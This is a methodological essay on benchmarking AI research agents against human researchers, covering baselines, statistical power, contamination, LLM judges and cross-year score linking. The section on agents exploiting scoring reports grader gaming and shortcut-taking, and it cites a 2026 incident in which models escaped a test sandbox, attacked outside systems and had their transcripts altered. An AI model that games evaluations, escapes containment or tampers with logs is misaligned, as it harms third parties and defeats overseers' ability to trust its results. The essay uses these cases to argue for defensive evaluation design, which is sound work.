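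None of these choices is wrong in itself, but readers need to know about them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for claims that covers the people, the task, the AI access, the comparison group, the effect with its interval, and the period. For the 2024 games, a claim in this form would be much longer than "humans beat AI" but harder to misread. An example might be that, at events between February and November 2024 where teams of about three volunteer researchers had a day to reproduce results from one of twelve papers, having to work through ChatGPT lowered the success rate by 59 percentage points (41 to 77) compared with using no AI.

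### Where the human results come from

Organisers can recruit people for the test, reuse results that people produced earlier, or compare AI with published papers.

Recruiting participants gives the organisers the most control, because they can assign people to groups at random and give them the same instructions, files and hours as the AI. But only people who are willing and free take part, and a busy specialist is less likely to volunteer than a doctoral student. The results also go out of date as researchers learn to use new tools, so the organisers have to pay for recruitment again.

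Reusing earlier human results costs almost nothing. The many-analyst studies provide dozens of independent human analyses, and those completed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were almost certainly not influenced by it, which is very hard to guarantee for new analyses. But the original organisers chose the participants and wrote the instructions for a different purpose, so the people and the AI may not have had quite the same task, as in Holtdirk and colleagues' comparison. Public results also become less useful over time, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on them.

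Published papers are the most heavily selected human work, and have usually been through years of revision. Comparing AI with them measures it against finished work that succeeded, not against what a researcher could produce in a week.

Recent papers can't be assumed to be unaided human work either. *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the extent of their AI use. The human papers in Project APE's tournament come from 2025 and 2026, so some probably involved help from AI, and nobody can reliably tell which.

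### Few researchers now avoid AI completely

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March had used generative AI in their research. In the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management's *AI Survey Questions and Results*, compiled in June, only 12% of respondents had used no AI tools for research or policy analysis in the past year. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues found in *AI in Science* (2026) that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used AI every day.

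Some researchers still work unaided. In the APPAM survey, 34% had not used AI for data analysis. Only 20% of Anthropic's respondents regularly used coding agents, including 39% of the economists and 6% of the communication researchers. Anthropic recruited these respondents for a study that offered free access to its tools, so the true rates in early 2026 were probably lower, though they may well have risen since.

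"Researchers with AI" covers everyone from people who ask a chatbot to polish a paragraph to people who give it the whole analysis. Organisers who let participants use whatever AI they like will measure a different mixture each year. The guidelines for randomized trials recommend fixing the model version throughout a study, and researchers should also report how much experience participants had with the model.

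Recruiting a comparison group that works without AI is becoming harder. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In METR's original study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new experiment, developers from that study took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less.

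METR considers the new estimates unreliable because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

The same selection would distort a comparison between AI and human researchers. The AI-free score would come from the people and tasks that need AI least, so unaided researchers would look better than they typically are. Assigning the tasks, as the AI Replication Games did, stops participants from holding any back. But people can still decline to take part, and giving up AI for a day is a much bigger sacrifice now than it was in 2024. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

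Organisers also have to make sure that the AI-free group doesn't use AI. *ABC-Bench* told its experts not to use AI, took screenshots while they worked and compared their answers with answers from AI models. Screenshots don't show phone use, and correct answers often look alike whoever wrote them. A rule that allows web searches but not AI is hard to apply, since search engines now display AI-written answers.

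### The case for three groups

If researchers who work without AI are so hard to find, organisers could measure them once and reuse the score for years. This frozen baseline would be cheaper than retesting every year, and it would also stay the same if human skills declined. People who rarely work without AI may get worse at working unaided, so yearly retests could show the gap narrowing even if AI had not improved.

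But a frozen human score applies only to the original tasks, which future models may have seen. It also can't show whether AI has caught up with researchers as they currently work. To measure that, a benchmark can test people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone on the same tasks in the same round.

Suppose people without AI score 70%, people with AI score 75%, and AI alone scores 80%. Comparing only the first two groups would show that AI helps researchers, and comparing only the first and third would show that AI has overtaken them. Comparing all three also shows that AI does better without human involvement, perhaps because people overrule it when it is right. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* cites earlier research in which people working with AI often did no better than AI alone, and sometimes did worse because they trusted it too much or too little.

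Many published claims don't specify which comparison they make. According to the guidelines for randomized trials, AI developers' capability thresholds often mention "expert-level" work without saying whether the experts can use AI. An agent that matches an unaided economist could still perform much worse than an economist using the same agent.

The best compromise is probably to collect a large AI-free baseline now, while enough researchers are still willing to work without AI and practised at it, and to use that baseline for as long as the tasks stay secret. Organisers could also test AI-assisted people and AI alone in every round, and recruit a new AI-free group every few years to check whether unaided performance has changed. Anthropic's survey is the first stage of a randomized experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code. It should show how much an agent helps them,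 but Anthropic doesn't describe testing the agent alone.

### What narrowing, matching and overtaking mean

Let the gap be the AI score minus the human score, so that it is negative while AI is behind. Each of the three verdicts depends on a confidence interval:

- **The gap narrows** when AI is behind and the interval for the change in the gap between two rounds lies entirely above zero.
- **AI matches people** when the whole interval for the gap lies within a margin that the organisers fixed in advance.
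- **AI overtakes people** when the whole interval for the gap lies above zero.

Suppose an AI system gets 85% on 200 tasks and people get 90% on 100 other tasks of the same kind. The gap is −5 points, and its standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 100) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points. The 95% interval is −5 ± 1.96 × 3.9, which runs from −12.7 to 2.7. It includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But if the margin is five points either way, the data don't establish a match, because people could easily be ten points better.

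Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that a non-significant difference can be weak evidence of equality. In one published comparison, two training methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers wanted to show that the methods were equal to within 0.01, but had trained only two models with each. Knopov and Shvai calculate that an experiment of that size had about a 3% chance of establishing equality. An 80% chance would have required twelve models per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

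The usual test for a match, called an equivalence test, uses a 90% interval. This keeps the risk of a false match at 5%, because the true gap can't be both below −5 and above 5, so the test can be wrong in only one direction at a time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −11.5 to 1.5, which extends below −5, so it doesn't establish a match either.

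The table shows how other results would be classified with a five-point margin.

| 95% interval for the gap (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −20 to −8 | AI is behind |
| −12.7 to 2.7 | Undecided |
| −3 to 2 | AI matches people |
| −3 to 9 | AI is no more than five points worse, and may be better |
| 1 to 4 | AI overtakes people, but by too little to matter |
| 6 to 12 | AI overtakes people by more than the margin |

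The fourth result is what statisticians call non-inferiority. It doesn't establish a match, because AI could be nine points better, but it may be all a journal needs to know before giving agents a job.

The margin largely determines how easy it is to match people. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) derives it from the intended use. A journal might accept a reproduction rate five points lower from a system that costs a tenth as much, but a shortfall of only one or two points in catching errors that could invalidate a paper. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether AI can replace people at labelling data, bases the margin on how much people differ from one another. That avoids an arbitrary number, but it makes matching easiest where human work is least consistent. Research experts given the same data can reach opposite conclusions, so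 such a margin could be wide enough that almost any competent-looking system would count as matching them.

### How many participants it takes

The calculation for the 85% and 90% scores assumes that every result is independent. If ten people did ten tasks each, the human results would be less informative than 100 separate attempts, because a strong participant tends to do well on all ten. With a correlation of 0.2 between tasks by the same person, the 100 results are worth only about 36 independent ones:

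100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36

The 95% interval for the gap then widens to about −16 to 6. Repeated AI runs raise a similar problem. Knopov and Shvai show that adding test items reduces the noise from the items but not the variation between separately trained models. Similarly, giving ten people more tasks doesn't remove the uncertainty from sampling only ten people.

The number of teams also limits how well a benchmark can track change. At the 2024 success rates of 94% for human-only teams and 37% for AI-led teams, an event with five teams per group gives a 95% interval for the gap of

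± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 5 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 5) ≈ ± 0.47

or 47 points either way. A single event could therefore barely distinguish a gap of 57 points from one of 10.

Now suppose organisers hold a second round in which AI-led teams succeed 57% of the time and human-only teams still succeed 94% of the time. The gap has narrowed by 20 points. Four success rates contribute to the uncertainty, two from each round. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level, the number of teams per group in each round is

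n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.056 + 0.233 + 0.056 + 0.245) / 0.20² ≈ 116

Each of the four numbers in the middle is one group's success rate multiplied by its failure rate. Two groups in two rounds would need about 464 teams, or roughly 1,300 people at the 2024 team size. The 2024 experiment had 288 people in three groups. With 35 teams per group, a second round could reliably detect only a narrowing of about 35 points or more.

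Current agents make this much more affordable because they don't need three people to pass files to a chatbot. Most of the uncertainty in the formula comes from the AI-led teams. If organisers ran an agent enough times to know its success rate on the chosen papers almost exactly, only the human terms would remain, and about 23 human teams per round would be enough. That figure is rough because only one or two of the 23 teams would be likely to fail. Extra runs on the same papers also wouldn't show how well the agent does on other papers.

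With human success rates of 94%, AI can also beat people by at most 6 percentage points. AI could show a larger lead on harder papers that people reproduce 70% of the time, but organisers would need about 82 human teams per round to detect the same 20-point change. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting framework, recommends calibrating baselines in a pilot, which would reveal a ceiling like this before organisers had recruited everyone.

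Proving a close match takes even more data. If AI and people both truly succeed 90% of the time, an equivalence test with a five-point margin needs about 620 independent results on each side for an 80% chance of establishing a match. With a 20-point margin, it needs about 39. The 2024 comparison between AI-assisted and human-only teams had an interval of −14 to 11 points, which would establish a match within 15 points but not within 10. Testing AI and people on the same tasks reduces the number of results needed if both tend to fail on the same ones.

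A benchmark that runs for years also has many chances to produce a false alarm. If AI and people are equal, each round has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that AI has overtaken people, and the chance of at least one such result in ten independent rounds is about 22%. The guidelines for randomized trials recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects. Using that threshold here would reduce the ten-round risk to about 2.5%, but detecting the 20-point narrowing would take roughly 200 teams per group instead of 116.

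## How should tasks be built and graded so that they stay valid for years?

Even with enough human participants, a comparison isn't valid if agents can look up the answers, some tasks are impossible, or the graders favour AI writing. Looking up answers becomes a bigger problem over time, because published tasks end up in training data and stronger agents find more ways to avoid doing the work. The safest design is to add unpublished studies every year, check what agents did as well as what they answered, and use a script to grade whatever has a right answer. Language models can help grade the rest, but only where experts have recently checked the models' judgement on the same kind of work.

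### Keeping the answers away from the model

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways an answer can reach a model. The table applies them to social science.

| Type | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test questions and answers were in the training data | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The questions are private, but the model has read the paper they come from | Use unpublished studies, or alter the data |
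| Temporal | A model asked to predict a trial's result learned it in training | Use results newer than the training data |
| Distributional | The study is new, but the model has seen many nearly identical ones | Change names, numbers and data, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The agent finds the answer online or in a leftover file during the test | Restrict web access, clean the files and read the logs |

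Keeping the questions private prevents only direct contamination, because the model may still have read the published papers they are based on. Prior knowledge counts as contamination when it lets the model get the right coefficient without doing the analysis. General knowledge of methods such as difference-in-differences does not count, since an agent is supposed to have it, as economists are.

Journals are a good source of unpublished studies because they hold accepted papers, with data and code, before anyone else can read them. Their data editors also find errors that the authors then correct. With the authors' permission, organisers could use the uncorrected version, which contains a real mistake that hardly anyone knows about. The organisers would have to run the test before the corrected version comes out.

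*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) shows how much this timing matters. Its author had helped correct several published theory papers and tested whether AI could find the same errors. The cleanest case in the study is the test on a 1985 paper by Tirole, because it was run at almost the same time as the correction appeared, with web search and the model's memory of earlier chats switched off.

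Newly published papers are easier to get, but many have already circulated as working papers, so organisers should go by the date of the first public version.

A benchmark also needs some items that stay the same for years, and no author will keep a study secret that long, so organisers could take a published paper, remove a random tenth of the people in its dataset and rerun the correct code. This changes the right answers, so an agent that recites the published coefficient will be wrong. Angulo and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both original and altered items. A clear drop on the altered items is evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on familiarity with the originals.

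Web access is harder to control, because real research uses the web. A reasonable compromise is to provide a frozen copy of the software packages, manuals and public datasets that the tasks need, and block everything else. Blocking only known benchmark pages isn't enough, since *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that matching web addresses catches only some of the pages that give an answer away.

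### What contamination tests miss

Organisers can also test whether a model has already seen the material. The simplest method is to search the training data for the test questions, but usually only the developer can do that, and it misses reworded text. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a fairly small model on reworded test items raised its performance to GPT-4's level.

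Testers who don't have the training data can ask the model what it remembers. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), some models can recreate a benchmark's questions from its name alone, but tests of this kind miss many cases. Alizadeh and colleagues' check, which asked agents to identify anonymised papers, has the same weakness, because a model may remember a result without recognising the paper's files.

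Another test, described in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), checks whether a model assigns higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. This can reveal that the benchmark was in the model's training data, but not whether the papers behind it were.

Other tests compare the model's behaviour on suspect items with its behaviour on items it can't have seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that the comparison items must be truly unseen but otherwise similar to the suspect ones, which is difficult to arrange. These tests also work poorly on models that reason at length. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests that such models learn a general method from leaked items and so also improve on similar unseen ones, which removes the difference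 the tests look for.

Even a sound test may have too few items to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination checks (60%) gave the right answer. They also provide a rough formula for the smallest share of seen items that a test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

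smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of independent items, and e is the average difference between seen and unseen items on the test's measure, in standard deviations. If a benchmark uses 60 papers and e is 0.5, the smallest detectable share is 2.486 / (0.5 × 7.75), or about 64%. The test would probably miss a model that had seen a third of the papers. Asking ten questions about each paper wouldn't help much, because questions about the same paper aren't independent.

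Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is inaccurate for small samples, so the 64% is only a rough guide. Still, finding no contamination is very weak evidence that a benchmark of this size is clean, and organisers should put most of their effort into prevention.

### Making sure the tasks work

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist built around two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and it should pass only if it has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven broke the first requirement, seven broke the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

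Some of the flaws inflated scores substantially. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, included impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent running GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to a cybersecurity benchmark and reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

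A research benchmark needs some impossible tasks too, because agents sometimes copy a number from the paper when the data to compute it are missing. The τ-bench result shows that such tasks should be rare and that organisers should pair them with possible ones. SocSci-Repro-Bench does this reasonably well. One of its papers reports how many people cheated on surveys in Germany and the United States, but only the German data are public, so the right answer is 0.236 for Germany and "No Data" for the United States. An agent that always answered "No Data" would get only 10 of the 221 questions right. But the benchmark also has 29 yes-or-no questions, and an agent could get about half of those right by guessing.

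Tasks can also become impossible by accident, for example when a download link expires or a new version of a package breaks old code. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixing software versions, freezing the test environment, clearing leftover files between tasks and running an automated solution to show that each task can be done. They also suggest investigating odd results in a pilot. If agents fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be broken, and if they pass only the hard ones, those may have a shortcut. Someone who didn't build the task should also complete it using only the files that participants will get.

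Alizadeh and colleagues avoided unstable answers by dropping any result that changed between runs. This is safe, but it excludes many analyses that involve simulation. Organisers could instead run the correct code many times and accept any answer within the range it produces.

The tasks should range from ones that most participants can finish to ones that nobody is expected to finish yet. On the hardest tasks, partial credit can show progress long before any agent completes one. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, divided the 39 replications in ReplicatorBench into 3,128 graded steps, about 80 per study. But an agent could earn credit for most of the steps in a study and still reach the wrong verdict, so organisers should also report how often agents reach the right one.

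### When agents exploit the scoring

If a test offers an easier way to score than doing the task, some agents will use it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found examples in its own evaluations. It divides them into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring system.

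Shortcuts in a task can raise scores greatly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without a shortcut in five cases, and finds that the shortcuts added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each case had a known shortcut, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

Much of this behaviour can be found by reading logs of what the agent did, but reading a few isn't enough. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs and someone reads 50 logs at random, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them shows cheating. CAISI therefore has language models read the logs, using a list of known risks for each benchmark, and people confirm the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reports.

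Log review can also correct scores that are too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the benchmark's instructions were to abstain when appropriate, but the scaffold's instructions were to return as much context as possible. Ambiguous tasks and rigid scoring can also make an agent look less able than it is.

Hidden checks catch cheating that a log reader might overlook. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent computes each score on test data that the competing agent never sees. A social-science benchmark could similarly run each participant's code on a slightly altered copy of the data. If the coefficients don't change at all, the participant probably typed them in. Organisers should run this check on people's work too.

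None of these measures is fully reliable. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Organisers therefore need a separate record of network traffic and file access that the agent can't reach. Angulo and colleagues also argue that telling an agent not to cheat isn't a safeguard, because it works only if the agent obeys.

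### Four ways to grade

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers | Coefficients, sample sizes and other results with a right answer | Repeats any mistake in the answer key |
| Rubric | Projects with many required parts | Can reward the right form with the wrong content |
| Expert panel | Design, importance and interpretation | Costs a lot, and experts disagree |
| LLM judge | Large numbers of written reports | Has biases that repeated grading doesn't remove |

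Comparing numerical answers with a reference is the cheapest and most consistent grading method, so organisers should use it wherever they can. For written work, a rubric breaks the grade into smaller questions. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) had two people grade 40 undergraduate projects with a 17-category, 45-point rubric, then used the results to develop an automatic grader. That grader gave projects by Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 85%, slightly above the 80% boundary between a B+ and an A−.

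This rubric suits a university course better than a research benchmark. It gives two points for the title, one point for avoiding a list of banned words, and one point for citing Python, but has no separate category for whether the results are correct. Hughes and Alexander noticed that AI-written sections often had the right words but communicated little. An agent that sees the rubric can satisfy many of its items without doing good research.

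Experts can notice an empty paragraph or a bad research design that no rubric anticipated. Their disagreements, which are considerable when they judge research questions, make a single expert's score unreliable, but averaging several scores helps. If the scores of any two experts have a correlation of r, the average of k experts has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where 1 would mean no random error. With r = 0.3, one expert has a reliability of 0.30, three have 0.56 and ten have 0.81. Improving the question can be cheaper than hiring ten experts. In CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, 45 scientists judged individual criticisms from AI and human peer reviews. For each one they considered whether it was correct, significant and supported by evidence, which is more specific than asking which review is better.

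### How reliable are LLM judges?

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which strong LLM judges matched human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. It also mentions two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel, so consistency alone is not evidence that a judge is right.

Judging research is harder. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) had GPT-4o referee finance papers from a conference held after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o could tell whether a paper was correct and clearly written, but not whether it was important. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result is consistent with newer models' trouble choosing research questions.

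The order in which a judge reads two answers can also affect its choice. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four older open-weight models compare pairs of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Random choices would reverse only half the time, so position must have influenced the judges. Comparing each pair in both orders, as Project APE does, guards against this if a win counts only when the judge picks the same answer both times.

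Awuni and colleagues also found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 6.7 percentage points on average. One likely reason is familiarity, since text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict. Using a judge from another company avoids this bias, but all language models may prefer AI writing to human writing. Project APE's judge may also prefer familiar topics.

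Adding more LLM judges doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias, because they would agree with each other and still differ from people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that LLM judges' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

### The Harvard referee-report experiment

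The strongest recent result for AI-written reviews depends heavily on an LLM judge. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 manuscripts submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give feedback before a paper goes to a journal. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 manuscript authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

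Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript, and GPT-5.5 compared that review with the human one in both orders. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, and its choice in the other two changed with the order (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026). At first, GPT-5.5 received only the two reviews. When King and Worthington also gave it the manuscript, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026).

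Three former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews AI had written, also preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. They hadn't read the manuscripts, so they couldn't easily tell whether the criticisms were correct. A separate check of individual claims addresses that weakness. It found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%), even though the AI reviews in this check came from a version without web search.

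Together, these results make it likely that the AI reviews were better for most papers. King and Worthington didn't test whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, although the results are hardly favorable to the service.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 is a good judge, because the editors preferred the AI review 87% of the time. A judge that always chose the AI review would have agreed with them just as often. Testing a judge requires many pairs in which the human work is better, as well as pairs in which the two are close in quality.

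### When an LLM judge is good enough

The case for LLM judges is mostly practical. They can grade thousands of reports, including every run of every new agent, which is too many for any panel of economists. Using the same model throughout also holds every report to the same standard, whereas panel members get tired and are replaced.

To justify using one, organisers should first have experts grade a random sample of the same reports without knowing who wrote them. The judge should agree with an expert about as often as two experts agree with each other. Organisers also need to measure whether it favours AI:

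bias = (judge's score − experts' score for AI work) − (judge's score − experts' score for human work)

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the research plans that Liu and colleagues collected, giving the AI plans an average of 4.47 out of five and the human plans 3.59. Human reviewers gave the AI plans 3.51 and the human plans 3.52. The bias in favor of the AI plans is therefore (4.47 − 3.51) − (3.59 − 3.52) = 0.89 points. A judge that scored both sets of plans too high by the same amount would have a bias of zero and wouldn't affect the comparison.

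Organisers should also test the judge with pairs of reports when they already know which one is better. They could add a serious error to a copy of a good report, or pad a copy with sentences that contribute nothing. A reliable judge should prefer the original in both cases. They need to repeat the whole audit whenever they change the judge. They also need to repeat it every year, because new agents may write in ways the judge has never been tested on.

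### Grading the conclusion separately

A grader that checks only an agent's estimate can miss a bad conclusion. Suppose two agents analyse a job-training lottery in one city, and both correctly estimate that training raised earnings by $1,200. One concludes that the programme helped its participants, while the other concludes that job training works everywhere. The grader would give both full marks, although results from one city can't support the second conclusion.

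An agent can also draw a sound conclusion from a wrong estimate. For example, it might make a mistake while merging files, get an estimate of $300 with a confidence interval from −$484 to $1,084, and correctly write that this doesn't show a clear effect. It should lose marks for the merge but not for the conclusion. Otherwise one mistake counts twice, and readers can't tell from the score whether the agent has trouble with data or with interpretation.

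Separate grades would also reveal when an agent's prompt changes its verdict but not its estimates. A script can check the verdict against a rule the agent wrote beforehand, but an expert must judge whether the conclusion claims more than the data can support.

### A task set for one year

The following design uses 60 papers each year. Twenty of them stay secret and are reused, and the other 40 are new each time.

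| Task | Fixed papers | Fresh papers | Time limit | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce five results with the code | 6 | 12 | 1 day | Script |
| Reproduce five results without the code | 5 | 10 | 2 days | Script |
| Find errors | 6 | 12 | 1 day | List of known errors, plus two economists |
| Answer a research question and write a report | 3 | 6 | 5 days | Script for the checks with right answers, plus three economists |

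The fixed papers are published studies with altered data. The fresh ones are accepted papers that journals haven't published yet. The organisers release the tasks based on these fresh papers after the round so that others can inspect them. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so the organisers need an agreement that the developer won't keep or train on them.

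In 11 of the 33 reproduction papers, the organisers remove the data needed for one of that paper's five results. An agent that always answered "cannot be obtained" would get only 11 of the 165 results right, or 7%.

Of the 18 papers used to test error-finding, six contain mistakes that data editors found and kept private. Another six contain planted errors. Three of these have one error each and three have four, because agents find a smaller share of the errors when a paper has several. The last six have no known errors and help measure false alarms. The two economists check every reported problem that isn't on the list of known errors, without knowing who reported it. If they confirm a new error, the organisers add it to the list and regrade everyone.

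Three researchers, each working alone with AI assistance, attempt each paper. This takes 333 working days and would cost about $317,000 at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used to value their experts' time. A group working without AI would add the same cost in the years that include one. Even so, the human success rate for reproduction with code would be based on only 54 attempts. If that rate were 70%, its 95% confidence interval would extend at least 12 percentage points in either direction.

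Each agent attempts every paper five times under the same time limits and a published budget. A language model reads all 300 of the agent's logs and flags possible cheating. People then check the flagged logs and 100 of the others. If they find no cheating in those 100, the true rate among unflagged logs could still be as high as about 3%.

With four agents, the report-writing task produces 207 reports, 27 by people and 180 by agents. Three economists grade all the human reports and one randomly chosen run per agent on each paper, which makes 63 reports. Two LLM judges from companies without an agent in the test grade all 207. If the difference between the judges' and economists' scores varies by about 0.6 points from report to report, the organisers can estimate the judges' bias to within about 0.3 points. That is enough to detect a bias like the one in Liu and colleagues' data but not to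 rule out one of 0.2 points, so the economists' scores should decide any close result between people and AI.

Finally, the organisers publish a short record with each score, listing the model, scaffold and budget, and whether each of the five types of contamination has been prevented, is still possible or is unknown. Such records are rare at present. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents that report AI evaluations. Only 13% of the documents gave the budget for getting the best performance out of the model, and none covered all five types of contamination. These figures are rough because the coders often disagreed.

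## How are scores from different years put on one scale?

If the best agent scores 60% on one year's tasks and 75% on the next year's, the model may have improved, but the tasks may also have become easier, the scaffold better or the budget larger. To separate these explanations, organisers have to include some of the same tasks, models and people in both rounds. They can then use a statistical model to put all the results on one scale. METR and Epoch AI publish long-running measures of this kind. Their experience suggests that the rate of progress is easier to measure than the level AI has reached, and that both measurements become uncertain once agents can do nearly all the tasks.

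### Repeating part of the old test

Two extra runs are enough to split the 15-point rise in this example.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 60% |
| Old | Old | New | 66% |
| New | Old | New | 71% |
| New | New | New | 75% |

Easier tasks account for 6 points, the new model for 5 and the new scaffold for 4. The split depends somewhat on the order of the changes, because a new model may benefit more from a new scaffold than an old one would. All four runs need the same budget, or the effect of a larger budget could be mistaken for that of a better model.

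Human scores need the same check. If they also rise, the organisers can give new participants some of the old tasks to find out whether people have improved. Tasks that stay the same from round to round are called anchor items. In the 60-paper design, the 20 secret papers would be the anchor items for both people and agents.

Old models are often hard to rerun. When METR expanded its set of software tasks in January 2026, it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some models were no longer available, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Organisers could include an open-weight model in every round, since anyone can keep a copy and run it years later.

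METR also changed the software it uses to run agents, so it tested five models on the same tasks with both versions. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. METR had to run both versions to learn that the differences were small compared with the effect of changing the tasks.

Organisers will also have to repair or replace faulty tasks. They should give the task set a new version number after each change, and plot scores from different versions on the same chart only if some models have been tested on both.

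### Linking two sets of tasks

Item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams, provides the mathematics. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the difference between a participant's ability θ and a task's difficulty b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is a logistic curve. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of these chances, so each round's scale has an arbitrary zero.

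Suppose organisers set the average difficulty of each year's tasks to zero, and three tasks appear in both years.

| Shared task | Difficulty on the 2027 scale | Difficulty on the 2028 scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The shared tasks haven't changed, but they look one unit easier in 2028 because the other tasks that year are harder. To put both years on the 2027 scale, the organisers add 1.0 to every 2028 ability and difficulty.

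Suppose the best agent in each year has an ability of 0.4 on that year's scale, which gives it a 60% chance of succeeding at an average task from that year. After the adjustment, the 2028 agent has an ability of 1.4 on the 2027 scale and would have an 80% chance of succeeding at an average 2027 task. The 2028 agent is much better, even though the two agents' raw scores are about the same.

A leaked anchor item exaggerates progress. If agents had seen the answer to task C before the 2028 round, its difficulty that year might be −1.5. The average difference would then be 1.67, and every 2028 agent would look two thirds of a unit better than it was. The organisers could drop C because its difference doesn't match those of A and B. If all three had leaked, their differences might match, and the best sign of the leak would be that people still found the tasks as hard as before.

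Three anchor items are too few in practice, because the differences usually vary more than in this example. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.8, the adjustment would have a standard error of 0.46 with three items and 0.18 with 20. Even with 20, the 95% interval would extend about nine percentage points either way for an agent near 50%, and running the agent more often wouldn't narrow it.

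An ability scale also helps in comparing people with AI. If people are one unit ahead, they might score 73% and AI 50% on moderately hard tasks, but 98% and 95% on easy ones. If a benchmark's tasks became easier, the gap could therefore shrink from 23 points to 3 with no change in anyone's ability.

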